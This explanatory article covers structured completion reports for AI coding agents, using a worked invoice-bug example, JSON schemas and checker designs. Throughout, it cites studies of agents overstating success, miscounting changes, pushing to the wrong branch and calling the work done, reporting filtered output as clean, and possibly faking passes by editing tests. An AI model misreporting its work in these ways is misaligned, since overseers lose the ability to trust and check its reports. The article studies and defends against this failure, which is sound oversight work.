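# Training AI agents to file structured, machine-readable completion reports

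## What a structured completion report is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps, for example to open files, run commands or fill in web forms. When it stops, it usually writes a prose message describing what it did. A structured completion report is a closing report with a fixed set of fields, such as the actions the agent took, the files it changed, the tests it ran and whether the task succeeded. Another program can read those fields and compare them with a record of the work. The report can replace the prose message or accompany it. Developers can get one by asking for it in the agent's instructions. Whether they should also train models to file it accurately depends on what a program can check.

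Closing reports matter because people increasingly hand a task to an agent and come back later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is often the main account anyone reads before accepting the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

### One small task

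Suppose a customer of an online shop orders goods for 100.00 with a discount of 10.00, and the invoice comes out at 80.00 instead of 90.00. A developer's only instruction to a coding agent is to fix the invoice total. The agent reads four files and finds that the cart code subtracts the discount and the invoice code then subtracts it again. It edits both so that only the invoice code subtracts the discount, then runs the shop's 42 automated tests. Two fail. One is an invoice test that has the incorrect 80.00 as its expected total, so the agent changes the expected total to 90.00. It runs the tests again, and 41 pass, but a refund test still fails. The agent stops there and writes its closing message.

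That attempt, from the instruction to the final message, is one run. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, the glossary for its agent-training toolkit, uses the term "rollout" instead, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial".

While the agent works, the software around the model executes each tool call and records the call and its result in a log. For the invoice bug, the log has nine entries: four file reads, three edits and two test runs with their output. The log can serve as evidence about the agent because the agent does not write it. Anthropic's broader term, "transcript", also includes the agent's own messages and reasoning, which are the parts that need checking.

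The environment state is the condition of the files, databases and services when the run ends. In the shop, three files have changed and 41 tests pass. The shop also now refunds 100.00 on an order that should have cost 90.00, because the refund code takes its amount from the cart and the cart no longer subtracts the discount. No log entry states this. Anthropic illustrates the difference between an agent's claim and the environment state with a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" even if the database contains no reservation. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build the agent a user wants, warns that a completed log entry does not prove that the files reached their intended state.

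### The same run, reported twice

As prose, the closing message might read:

> I fixed the invoice total. The cart and the invoice both subtracted the discount, so I kept the subtraction only in the invoice. One test had the old, wrong total as its expected value, and I corrected it. All tests now pass except one refund test, which looks unrelated.

As a structured report with four fields, in JSON (a plain-text notation of names and values that nearly every programming language can read), the run might look like this:

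```json
{
  "actions": {"read_file": 4, "edit_file": 3, "run_tests": 2},
  "files_changed": ["cart.py", "invoice.py", "test_invoice.py"],
  "tests_run": {"passed": 41, "failed": ["test_refund_total"]},
  "outcome_status": "partly_succeeded"
}
```

A person would learn more from the prose version. It gives the cause of the bug and mentions the edit to the test, which a careful reviewer would want to check, since an agent can also make a failing test pass by changing what the test expects. But it ends with a wrong guess, "looks unrelated". The agent never ran the refund test on the original code, so nothing in the log supports that claim. The JSON version contains no guesses or explanations, and a program can look up every value in it.

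Some researchers ask agents for both a free-text report and a structured claim. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, has the agent end an attempt by calling a function with two arguments, a free-text report and a success claim. It compares only the claim with an independent verifier's result. It counts attempts without a claim separately, because when the system cuts an agent off, the agent's final judgement is unknown.

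### Valid, true and complete

A report's schema defines its fields, their types and their allowed values. For the invoice report, a schema would require all four fields, with the changed files as a list of text strings, the counts as whole numbers, and the outcome status as succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or unverified. JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, sets these rules with keywords such as "type", "required" and "enum" (a list of permitted values), as the examples in its *Get started* show.

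A validator is a program that accepts or rejects a document against a schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires validation to depend only on the schema and the document. A separate program could consult outside data, but the draft leaves that out of the specification. The validator therefore does not check the invoice report against the shop.

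A report is valid if its format fits the schema, true if every value in it agrees with the log and the environment state, and complete if it conveys every fact about the run that affects what the reader should do next. If 41 were changed to 42 in the invoice report and the list of failed tests were emptied, the report would still be valid but no longer true. As written, it is valid and true but not complete, because none of its four fields can record the rewritten test or the broken refunds. The prose message conveys the rewritten test but gets the refunds wrong.

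Valid reports are easy to produce. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and software can block every token that would break the schema. This technique is called constrained decoding, and *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) covers several tools that use it. With such a tool, an agent would file a valid report even if it had no information about what happened in its run.

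Output can fit a schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema, and asking for the answer in JSON. The models' output fitted the schema almost every time, but the best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on transcribed document images and 23.7% on transcripts of meetings. This scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". A gap remains even with partial credit for overlapping words. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 0.87 on that measure and 0.99 on fitting the schema. The models were extracting facts from documents, which is easier in some ways than describing one's own work and harder in others, and the ranking included a model from the researchers' own company.

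An agent can also fill a field with the same valid value every time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, where the agent finishes by writing a status of success or fail to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Their status carried no information, so Advani excluded them from the analysis.

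A checker is a program that tests whether a report is true by comparing each field with the log or the environment state. It can be simple. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares seven agent frameworks on one software task, queried the repository after each run instead of asking the agent whether it had succeeded. The study tested whether the branch existed, the file contained the patched content, a pull request was open and the reported file count was right. Checking for completeness also requires someone to decide which log entries are important, because the log does not mark them. With a structured report, they make most of that decision in advance, by choosing the fields.

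### How training reaches a report

Developers train agents on tasks largely through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and score. The model attempts a task several times, a program (the verifier) gives each run a reward, which according to NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* is typically a number between 0.0 and 1.0, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring runs become more likely and low-scoring runs less so. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, sets out a common form. For a task $Q$ the model produces attempts $a_1, \ldots, a_G$, and the verifier returns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if attempt $a_i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. In the simplest textbook version, the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

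$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid Q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid Q)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the attempt and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group.

The closing message is part of $a_i$, so training reinforces or discourages it along with the rest of the run. Suppose four runs on the invoice bug earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 from a verifier that checks only the code. The average is 0.5, so everything in the two successful runs gets a weight of +0.5 and everything in the two failed runs gets −0.5. Training then makes an honest admission at the end of a failed run less likely, along with the bad code, and a boastful message at the end of a successful run more likely. Training selects for accurate reports only if something scores the report. This calls for a report reward, separate from the task reward and given for describing the run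 accurately whatever its outcome. Yang and colleagues recommend the same separation because an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and a finished one inaccurately.

What the score measures is just as important. *ReSyn* mentions that developers sometimes add a reward for format, but that reward alone teaches a model only to produce valid output.

### Why prose is hard to score

To score the prose message about the invoice, a program must work out what the agent claimed before it can compare those claims with the log. It has to translate "All tests pass now except one" into 41 passes and one failure, and "I corrected that" into an edit to a particular line of a particular test file. "Looks unrelated" is either a claim about cause or a passing impression, and reasonable readers could disagree about which.

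Advani ran into this with a far simpler question, whether an agent's last message claimed success or admitted failure. The messages came from 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Two lists of text patterns, one with phrases such as "all set" and the other with phrases such as "unable", left 361 messages undecided, about a fifth. On a sample of 200 messages that the patterns had decided, they agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time. GPT-5, given the same messages and definitions, agreed 83.5% of the time. In AppWorld, the same question could be answered without reading any messages, because the agent's answer was already a value in a database.

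Developers usually get around the problem by using a second language model as a judge, but judges also make errors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false note could overturn up to 40% of tool-using judges' correct verdicts. In training, such errors are worse than random noise, because any wording that wins undeserved credit from the judge becomes more common. NVIDIA's *Verification Patterns* lists four ways to score an agent: compare its output with a known answer, inspect the state it left behind, ask a model to judge, or use a model trained on human preferences. When reports are in free prose, developers tend to rely on the last two methods, which depend on a model's opinion. If a report is divided into fields, a program can compare it directly with the log and the environment state.

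### What fixed fields gain and lose

The benefit of this structure is exact checking. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with softer kinds of reward, says that deterministic checkers such as test suites give reliable rewards that the model cannot directly manipulate. This holds only while the agent cannot edit what the checker reads. The invoice agent's edit to a test file was honest, but a checker that relied on that file would also have accepted a dishonest edit. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as strengths of grading by code, and brittleness as a weakness, because code may reject a correct answer that does not match the expected pattern.

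There is also some evidence that false claims are concentrated where a field could catch them. In the part of *AgentSWE* where agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Outcome status is a single field, and a checker for it would test the claim that all nine contradicted reports made.

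The information that a structured report leaves out is harder to count. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent tested a plugin by starting it alone with a mock client in place of the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A field for tests run would have correctly recorded one pass but left out the mock client. In another session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request that the user wanted updated followed a branch in a contributor's copy. A report with fields for status, actions, files and tests could have been accurate in the last three. No field would have recorded where the push went, and only a checker that looked at the pull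 request itself would have caught the false status.

The usefulness of a structured report therefore depends largely on whether its designer can name, before the run, the facts a reader will need after it. That seems plausible for routine work that fails in familiar ways, but doubtful for open-ended work. The designer can add a free-text field for anything the other fields leave out, but the facts nobody foresaw will end up there, and that field is as hard to score as the free-form closing message the report replaces.

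## Choosing the fields and deciding who fills them in

A designer who has to name the useful facts before the run should know which facts agents tend to get wrong. Yang and colleagues counted these errors for coding agents, using two ways of sampling SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions whose developers had opted into logging.

### What coding agents misreport

The 37% figure comes from a random sample of 500 sessions, from which the researchers took one complete report each where they could. Thirty-three sessions yielded no report, 16 reports fell outside the study's scope and another 16 stayed undecided, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than they did, but not merely because a test was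 missing. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Claims that the researchers could not settle were not counted, so the true share in these reports may be higher. Developers who publish their sessions are also early adopters, and results for private company code may differ.

The breakdown of what goes wrong comes from a different sample, the 20,574 real sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. However, the rise was not statistically significant in either code editor sessions or command-line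 sessions when Tang and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately.

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations and kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, which left 395 claims. For 56 of these, the records were not enough to determine what had happened. Two authors independently sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.757.

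The subtypes form four groups. Overstated task success accounts for 235 claims (69.3%), misreported observations for 45 (13.3%), faulty technical explanations for 42 (12.4%) and misattributed evidence for 28 (8.3%). The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can carry several labels. The table lists the subtypes and counts from Yang and colleagues, along with a field that might hold each kind of fact.

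| Subtype | Claims | Possible field | Could a program settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misreported observations* | | | |
| Wrong quantity | 11 | Counts of files, tests or items | Yes, by recounting |
| Wrong account of an action | 13 | Actions taken, files changed | Yes |
| Wrong result of a check | 21 | Checks run, with their results | Yes, if the log kept the full result |
| *Misattributed evidence* | | | |
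| Wrong source | 3 | Where a piece of information came from | Sometimes |
| Wrong object | 13 | Which component each edit touched | Partly |
| Wrong version | 12 | Version tested, version delivered | Yes |
| *Overstated task success* | | | |
| Overstated completeness | 110 | List of requirements, each with a status | Only with a checkable list |
| Overstated handling of conditions | 71 | Conditions tested | Only whether a test of them ran |
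| Intermediate result taken as proof | 56 | What each check exercised | Only whether the check ran |
| *Faulty technical explanations* | | | |
| Unsupported cause | 25 | Suspected cause, marked as a guess | No |
| Incorrect technical rule | 17 | None | No |

Most of the errors in the upper half are easy to picture as wrong entries in fields. In one session the agent added four to-do files to the six already there and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. In another, the agent claimed to have updated seven places with a new tooltip, but in one of them it had only imported the tooltip's code. A third agent pushed a fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR", but that pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes) had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

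### How much exact checking could reach

The first two groups contain 45 and 28 claims, so without a checkable list of requirements, exact checking could have reached at most 73 of the 339 disputed claims, or about 22%. This figure is calculated from Yang and colleagues' counts; they do not report it. It is an upper limit because any claim in both groups is counted twice.

The practical figure is probably lower. One user wanted an error message shown on a certain card in the interface, but the agent edited a similar list on the settings page and reported that it had changed the card. A field for changed files would have accurately listed the file the agent edited, but the reader would still have had to notice that it was the wrong file. If the 16 claims about wrong sources and wrong objects are excluded for this reason, 57 remain, or about 17%.

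These shares may not hold in general, because the sample includes only claims that a user challenged and an agent then admitted were wrong. Users are more likely to notice a feature that still does not work than a wrong file count, and many will not bother to dispute a wrong count, so small errors in counts could well be more common in ordinary reports than they are here.

Most of the remaining claims overstate success. An outcome status field can catch them only if a program can determine whether the task succeeded. Training tasks usually come with such a program, but developers often have only the existing tests, which can pass on unfinished work. In one session, the task was to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests of this passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. The code skipped the indexes whenever a table already had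 a composite key, but neither test covered that case, so a status checker relying on them would have accepted the agent's claim.

### Fields the software can fill

For each field, someone has to decide whether the agent or the software around it writes the value. The list of changed files is the clearest case for using the software, which can easily produce the exact list by comparing the files before and after the run (a diff). On the invoice bug, it would return `cart.py`, `invoice.py` and `test_invoice.py`. The agent's own list would add nothing, because the reader should use the diff if the two disagree.

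Software can also fill in the commands the agent ran, their results, the starting and final versions of the code, and the branch that received a push. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) takes this furthest, proposing a signed record of agent work in which the software running the agent writes every entry and the session logs stay out of the agent's reach. The schema requires the result, the accountable person, and the start and end times. The starting version of the code, the requirements and the agent's intent are optional. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, and they don't report any use of the design. They note that a valid signature would show that nobody altered the record, but not that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

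Software can also accurately record output that is incomplete. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent ran a code-quality tool and filtered its output to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside warnings. If the log holds only the filtered line, a program that reads the log has no more information than the agent had. For important checks, it is safer to have the software run the tool itself and keep the full output.

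### Is the agent's copy worth having?

There are still three possible reasons to ask the agent for a fact that the software already has.

A field that a program can score exactly gives a clean training signal, and a developer might hope that a model rewarded for listing its files correctly will also become more accurate about matters nobody can check. This argument seems weak for a list of files. An agent can run the diff command and copy the answer, so the reward teaches it to copy. If it already gets the list right every time, every attempt earns the same reward and it learns nothing from the field. The argument is better for fields that a program can check and agents get wrong, such as test results or the version tested. Whether accuracy there would spread to other fields is an open question. Yang and colleagues say that the effect of claim-level feedback on agents' reports remains to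 be tested.

Another reason to have the agent fill in a status field is that it must commit to a single value, whereas in prose it can hedge in one sentence and promise in the next. The agent whose plugin later hung had written that it "should" start normally, asked the user to retry, and then closed with an assurance. This reason hardly applies to the list of changed files, which leaves little room for interpretation. Committing to a value in one field also doesn't ensure that the others are correct. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports a study of coding agents in which all 122 final labels were correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond what the agent had permission to do. In another of Gao's studies, with thirteen tasks, correctly reported facts did not always lead to the verdict that the task asked for. These results are a good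 reason to keep the status and the facts in separate fields and to check both.

The last reason, and a stronger one, is that the agent's copy can show whether the agent has a correct picture of its own work. An agent that believes there are 14 to-do items when there are ten will act on that belief in its next step, and so will any agent that takes over from its notes. Comparing the agent's list with the diff is an easy way to spot a possible error. Sometimes a mismatch has a harmless cause, such as a formatting tool that rewrote a file the agent never opened, but a reviewer would want to know that too. The comparison works only if the agent writes its list before it sees the diff, which makes it a test of recall, and a developer who simply wants the right answer would rather have the agent look it up. The copy therefore belongs in training and monitoring. The reader of a report needs to see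 only the computed list, with a note if the two differ.

### What only the agent can supply

A log records what happened, and software can detect a missing step only if it was programmed to expect that step. The agent therefore has to report the steps it skipped, the checks it considered but did not make, its doubts, and the reasons for its choices.

A field for doubts would also let agents report guesses as guesses. While repairing an audio player that produced no sound, an agent received an assessment suggesting that one component might not be passing audio on. Its final report stated as fact that the component produced a stream without audio data, though nothing in the session had isolated that component as the cause. Yang and colleagues count 25 disputed claims of this kind. With a field for suspected causes, the agent could have passed on the same idea, which may have been useful, without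 presenting it as settled.

A program can check some of these fields, but only when the agent fills them in. If the agent writes that it did not run the refund test on the original code, a program can search the log for a run that refutes this, but it has no statement to check if the agent leaves the field empty. A program can't check doubts and reasons even in this limited way, because the log contains no record of them beyond what the agent wrote while working.

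Agents rarely volunteer such information, but they often produce it on request. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hooks pause the agent at certain points and have it check whether the instructions left an important choice open, whether a change of plan needs disclosure or approval, and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In five research tasks, Codex disclosed the key issues with this step but not without it. Because the tasks were few and came from documented failures, the result shows that asking can work but not how often it does.

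### Required or optional

*Software Delegation Contracts*, a pilot study published in 2026, has more direct evidence on what happens when a developer makes a field compulsory. Coding agents did similar work under an ordinary instruction, under a written contract that set terms for the job, and under a contract that also demanded a fixed bundle of evidence. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) gives the share of reports that contained each element:

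| Element of the report | Ordinary instruction | Contract | Contract with evidence bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agents given the ordinary instruction did the work just as successfully, but they reported only the fix and left out what a reviewer would need to judge it. No agent mentioned remaining risks in any of the 60 runs under the first two conditions. The last column comes from only four runs, and all the percentages measure whether an element was present, not whether it was accurate. Even so, the rise from 0% to 100% is hard to explain by anything other than the demand.

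Fields that only the agent can fill in should be required. If a field is missing, the reader can't tell whether the agent had nothing to add or never considered the matter. A required list can still be empty, but an agent that submits an empty list of skipped steps is claiming that it skipped none, and a reader can hold it to that claim.

Requiring agents to fill in fields makes reports longer and slower to read. In the pilot, the average report grew from 769 characters to 1,661 and then to 2,716. An agent that must write something under "doubts" may also invent a doubt. It helps to require few fields, to allow an empty list where nothing applies, and to allow "unverified" where the agent does not know. Without the "unverified" option, constrained decoding would force the agent to pick an answer it cannot support.

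### A status for work nobody has checked

The same reasoning applies to the outcome status. If an agent finishes its edits but cannot run the program, no one can tell whether it succeeded. If the schema offers only success and failure, agents will probably choose success, because the work looks finished to them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a structured format for test results and task status, and ordinary text for progress notes. Its sample file marks each test as passing, failing or not started.

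Agents could overuse "unverified", since it is never badly wrong. To limit this, "succeeded" can require that a relevant check passed on the final version of the work, and "unverified" can require that no such check ran. A program can then use the log to test whether the agent chose the correct value.

Even a well-defined status is still the agent's claim. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes that an agent's own report should move an attempt no further than a stage called "outcome ready", and that the work becomes complete when independent evidence confirms it. Her evidence includes a set of 1,750 runs by four models, in which one model submitted work in every trial but only 44% of its submissions passed an outside test. A structured report should therefore have separate fields for the agent's status and the checker's, and neither should overwrite the other.

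### Naming the version tested

A test result is evidence about the code as it stood when the test ran. In the part of *AgentSWE* where agents built other agents from scratch, the records contradicted six final reports. In four of these, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified it, but the code covered by the claim had never run in its final form. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in production, where an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, and the new one had not started.

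Software can easily compute a short fingerprint of the files, such as the identifier that version-control systems give each saved version, and attach it to every check. If the fingerprint on the last test run differs from that of the final files, the agent edited something after testing. Jarmak also ties each verdict to the version of the checking program and the environment in which it ran, since a change in either can change the result. The agent should not fill in any of these values, because it could only copy them, and a copying error would spoil the comparison.

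### A status for every requirement

Overstated completeness is the largest subtype, with 110 claims. In a typical case, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, saw that the project built without errors, and reported "All changes are in place", but the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries that still used plain text boxes. A list of requirements, each with its own status, can show that the agent did only half the job, which a single outcome status cannot.

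Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how an agent resuming a large project would see that much of it existed and declare the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had a first agent expand the request into a JSON file of requirements. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the file listed more than 200 features, each with a description, steps for testing it and a field called `passes`, which started as false. Anthropic told later agents to change only that field. It chose JSON because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one.

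In that design, the agent that builds a feature also marks it as passed. A later post by Anthropic gives reasons to doubt this arrangement. Agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The engineer who wrote the post had a second agent do the judging, and the two agents agreed on what "done" meant before any coding began. For one stage of a game-making program, they settled on 27 criteria, and the second agent then tested the running program against them. In early runs, the second agent found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer needed several rounds of corrections to make it strict enough.

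If a project had a complete list and an exact check for every entry, the 110 claims about completeness would join the 73, and checking could reach at most 183 of the 339 disputed claims, or 54%. This limit is optimistic because, as Kainan and Hershman point out, comparing fields cannot settle whether a code change matches a requirement written in prose. Somebody must think of each requirement and turn it into a test. In the dropdown case, thinking of the requirement means knowing beforehand that the page had more than one set of controls.

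Many requirements are nevertheless known at the start. In 27.56% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, Tang and colleagues also found a violated constraint that the developer had stated explicitly. In these cases the agent reported a condition as met despite visible evidence that it was not. Such stated constraints can go straight onto the list. Some requirements can apply to every task. For coding, a useful one is that each test that passed before the run must still pass after it.

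### An example schema

The schema below is for coding agents and has fifteen fields. Software fills in seven and the agent fills in eight. The table shows a candid agent's report on the invoice run. It assumes a list of two requirements: R1, that the example order produces an invoice of 90.00, and R2, the standing rule that previously passing tests still pass. v0, v1 and v2 are successive versions of the code.

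| Field | Filled by | Value for the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| `start_revision` | System | v0 |
| `final_revision` | System | v2 |
| `files_changed` | System | `cart.py`, `invoice.py`, `test_invoice.py` |
| `checks_run` | System | Test suite on v1 (2 failures) and on v2 (1 failure) |
| `newly_failing_tests` | System | `test_refund_total` |
| `pushed_to` | System | Nothing pushed |
| `requirements_checked` | System | R1 met, R2 not met |
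| `files_recalled` | Agent | The same three files |
| `requirements_claimed` | Agent | R1 met, R2 unverified |
| `outcome_status` | Agent | Partly succeeded |
| `steps_skipped` | Agent | None |
| `checks_not_made` | Agent | Did not run the refund test on the original code |
| `doubts` | Agent | The refund failure may be unrelated |
| `choices` | Agent | Changed a test's expected total from 80.00 to 90.00, because the old value included the double discount |
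| `notes` | Agent | The cart and the invoice both subtracted the discount |

The software fills `newly_failing_tests` by running the whole suite on v0 and again on v2. The refund test passed on v0, so the agent's edits broke it. A reader who sees this result next to the agent's doubt can dismiss the doubt at once. The `choices` field alerts the reviewer to the rewritten test, which the four-field report could not do. The `notes` field holds free text for everything else.

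The agent receives only its own eight fields and completes them before the software adds the other seven. In JSON Schema the whole report looks like this, with `x-filled-by` as an added label that validators ignore:

```json
{
  "$defs": {
    "texts": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "statuses": {
      "type": "object",
      "additionalProperties": {"enum": ["met", "not_met", "unverified"]}
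    }
  },
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "start_revision": {"x-filled-by": "system", "type": "string"},
    "final_revision": {"x-filled-by": "system", "type": "string"},
    "files_changed": {"x-filled-by": "system", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
    "checks_run": {
      "x-filled-by": "system",
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "command": {"type": "string"},
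          "revision": {"type": "string"},
          "exit_code": {"type": "integer"},
          "failures": {"type": "integer"}
        },
        "required": ["command", "revision", "exit_code"]
      }
    },
    "newly_failing_tests": {"x-filled-by": "system", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
    "pushed_to": {"x-filled-by": "system", "type": ["string", "null"]},
    "requirements_checked": {"x-filled-by": "system", "$ref": "#/$defs/statuses"},

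    "files_recalled": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
    "requirements_claimed": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "$ref": "#/$defs/statuses"},
    "outcome_status": {
      "x-filled-by": "agent",
      "enum": ["succeeded", "partly_succeeded", "failed", "unverified"]
    },
    "steps_skipped": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
    "checks_not_made": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
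    "doubts": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
    "choices": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "$ref": "#/$defs/texts"},
    "notes": {"x-filled-by": "agent", "type": "string"}
  },
  "required": [
    "start_revision", "final_revision", "files_changed", "checks_run",
    "newly_failing_tests", "pushed_to", "requirements_checked",
    "files_recalled", "requirements_claimed", "outcome_status",
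    "steps_skipped", "checks_not_made", "doubts", "choices", "notes"
  ],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

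## Checking each field against the record

A schema fixes what a report contains, and a checker then has to decide whether each value is true. The easiest report to check is the four-field one from the invoice run, because the agent writes every value and the software has its own record of all four facts. Suppose the agent had filed a careless version of it:

```json
{
  "actions": {"read_file": 4, "edit_file": 3, "run_tests": 2},
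  "files_changed": ["cart.py", "invoice.py"],
  "tests_run": {"passed": 41, "failed": ["test_refund_total"]},
  "outcome_status": "succeeded"
}
```

The agent has left out the test file it edited and called the run a success, perhaps because it assumed the refund failure was unrelated. The report's values don't contradict one another, because an agent can make three edits to two files and a task can succeed while an unrelated test fails. The errors appear only when a program compares the report with the record.

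### Changed files

The checker gets the true list from the diff. The strictest score is an exact match, which is 1 if the two lists contain the same files and 0 otherwise. It gives the careless report the same 0 as a report that names three wrong files. Precision and recall are more informative. If $R$ is the set of files the agent reported and $D$ is the set of files in the diff, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap D|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap D|}{|D|}$$

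The agent reported two files and both are in the diff, so precision is 2/2 = 1. Three files changed, so recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. Low precision means the agent claimed changes it did not make, and low recall means it left changes out. Omissions are usually worse for a reviewer, who may never open a file that the report does not mention. Precision and recall are usually combined into the F1 score (their harmonic mean), which is 0.8 here. But an agent that changed two files and reported three would also get 0.8, so it is better to report precision and recall separately.

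The designer also has to settle some awkward cases. `cart.py` and `./cart.py` are the same file, so the checker must put paths into one form before it compares them. If a run changed nothing and the agent reported nothing, both fractions are 0/0, and the checker should count that as a match. Commands can also create files. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, installing a JavaScript package had generated `package-lock.json`. An agent that lists only the files it edited by hand would leave that out, so the instructions have to state whether generated files count. A diff compares only the start and end of a run, so if the agent edited a file and then restored it, only the log will record the edit.

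### Actions

To check actions, the checker should count each tool's successful calls in the log, not all the calls the agent requested. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real coding sessions and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never took effect. A checker that counted requests would confirm all 40. Their design records a change as proposed when the agent requests it and as acknowledged only when a matching success arrives. Failures and timeouts get their own labels.

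The log can also have gaps. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool for reviewing agent sessions that captures events from Codex through hooks. They warn that hooks may miss some tool calls, so they rebuild the session from a full copy of the transcript and mark any rows their program does not recognize. If an agent reports an action that the log lacks, the checker should return "not found" unless the developer knows the log is complete, because training could otherwise punish the agent for an accurate report.

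### Test results

A test result needs four facts behind it, and each one rules out a different mistake:

- The command shows which tests the agent asked for, since a pass on one easy file is weaker evidence than a pass on the whole suite.
- The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, with 0 meaning success by convention.
- The test count matters because some test runners return 0 even when they find no tests to run.
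- The code revision shows whether the agent edited anything after the test.

In the invoice run, the last test command ran on v2, the final version, and returned exit code 1, with 41 of 42 tests passing. The agent reported 41 passes and named the one failure, so this field is true.

A pass-or-fail field cannot record a test that never started. Gao describes an agent repairing Django, a Python web framework, that added an undefined name to a function. The test runner called the same function at startup, so it crashed before running either of the two requested test suites. The agent still claimed a fix. Gao records such results as unknown, because a crash at startup does not show whether the repair works. A checker should do the same and treat any claim of a pass as unsupported.

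Gao also sets a useful standard for a supported claim of completion in these repair experiments. The agent must have edited something and declared the work finished. Each named check must have passed in its latest run, on the exact final version of the source, and must pass again after the agent has stopped. This second run protects against a stale or misread log, but it can produce false mismatches if a test is flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

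### Outcome status

The checker compares the outcome status with the final environment state. For the invoice run, it tests the two listed requirements. The example order now produces an invoice of 90.00, so R1 is met, but a refund test that used to pass now fails, so R2 is not met. The correct status is "partly succeeded", so the agent's "succeeded" is a false success.

A claim of success can also be correct by luck. If the agent never tested its final version, it had no grounds for the claim even if the code works. The checker therefore needs to look at the log as well as the environment state:

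| Claimed status | Final state | Check of the final version in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Works | Passed | True and supported |
| Succeeded | Works | None ran | True but unsupported |
| Succeeded | Broken | Any | False success |
| Unverified | Either | None ran | Accurate |
| Unverified | Either | Ran and gave a result | Wrong, because the agent had a result |

Unsupported claims may be common. Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Their classifier makes mistakes, and the 95% interval runs from 17.1% to 35.7%. They also found that, of 322 to-do items agents had marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. The work may still have been correct.

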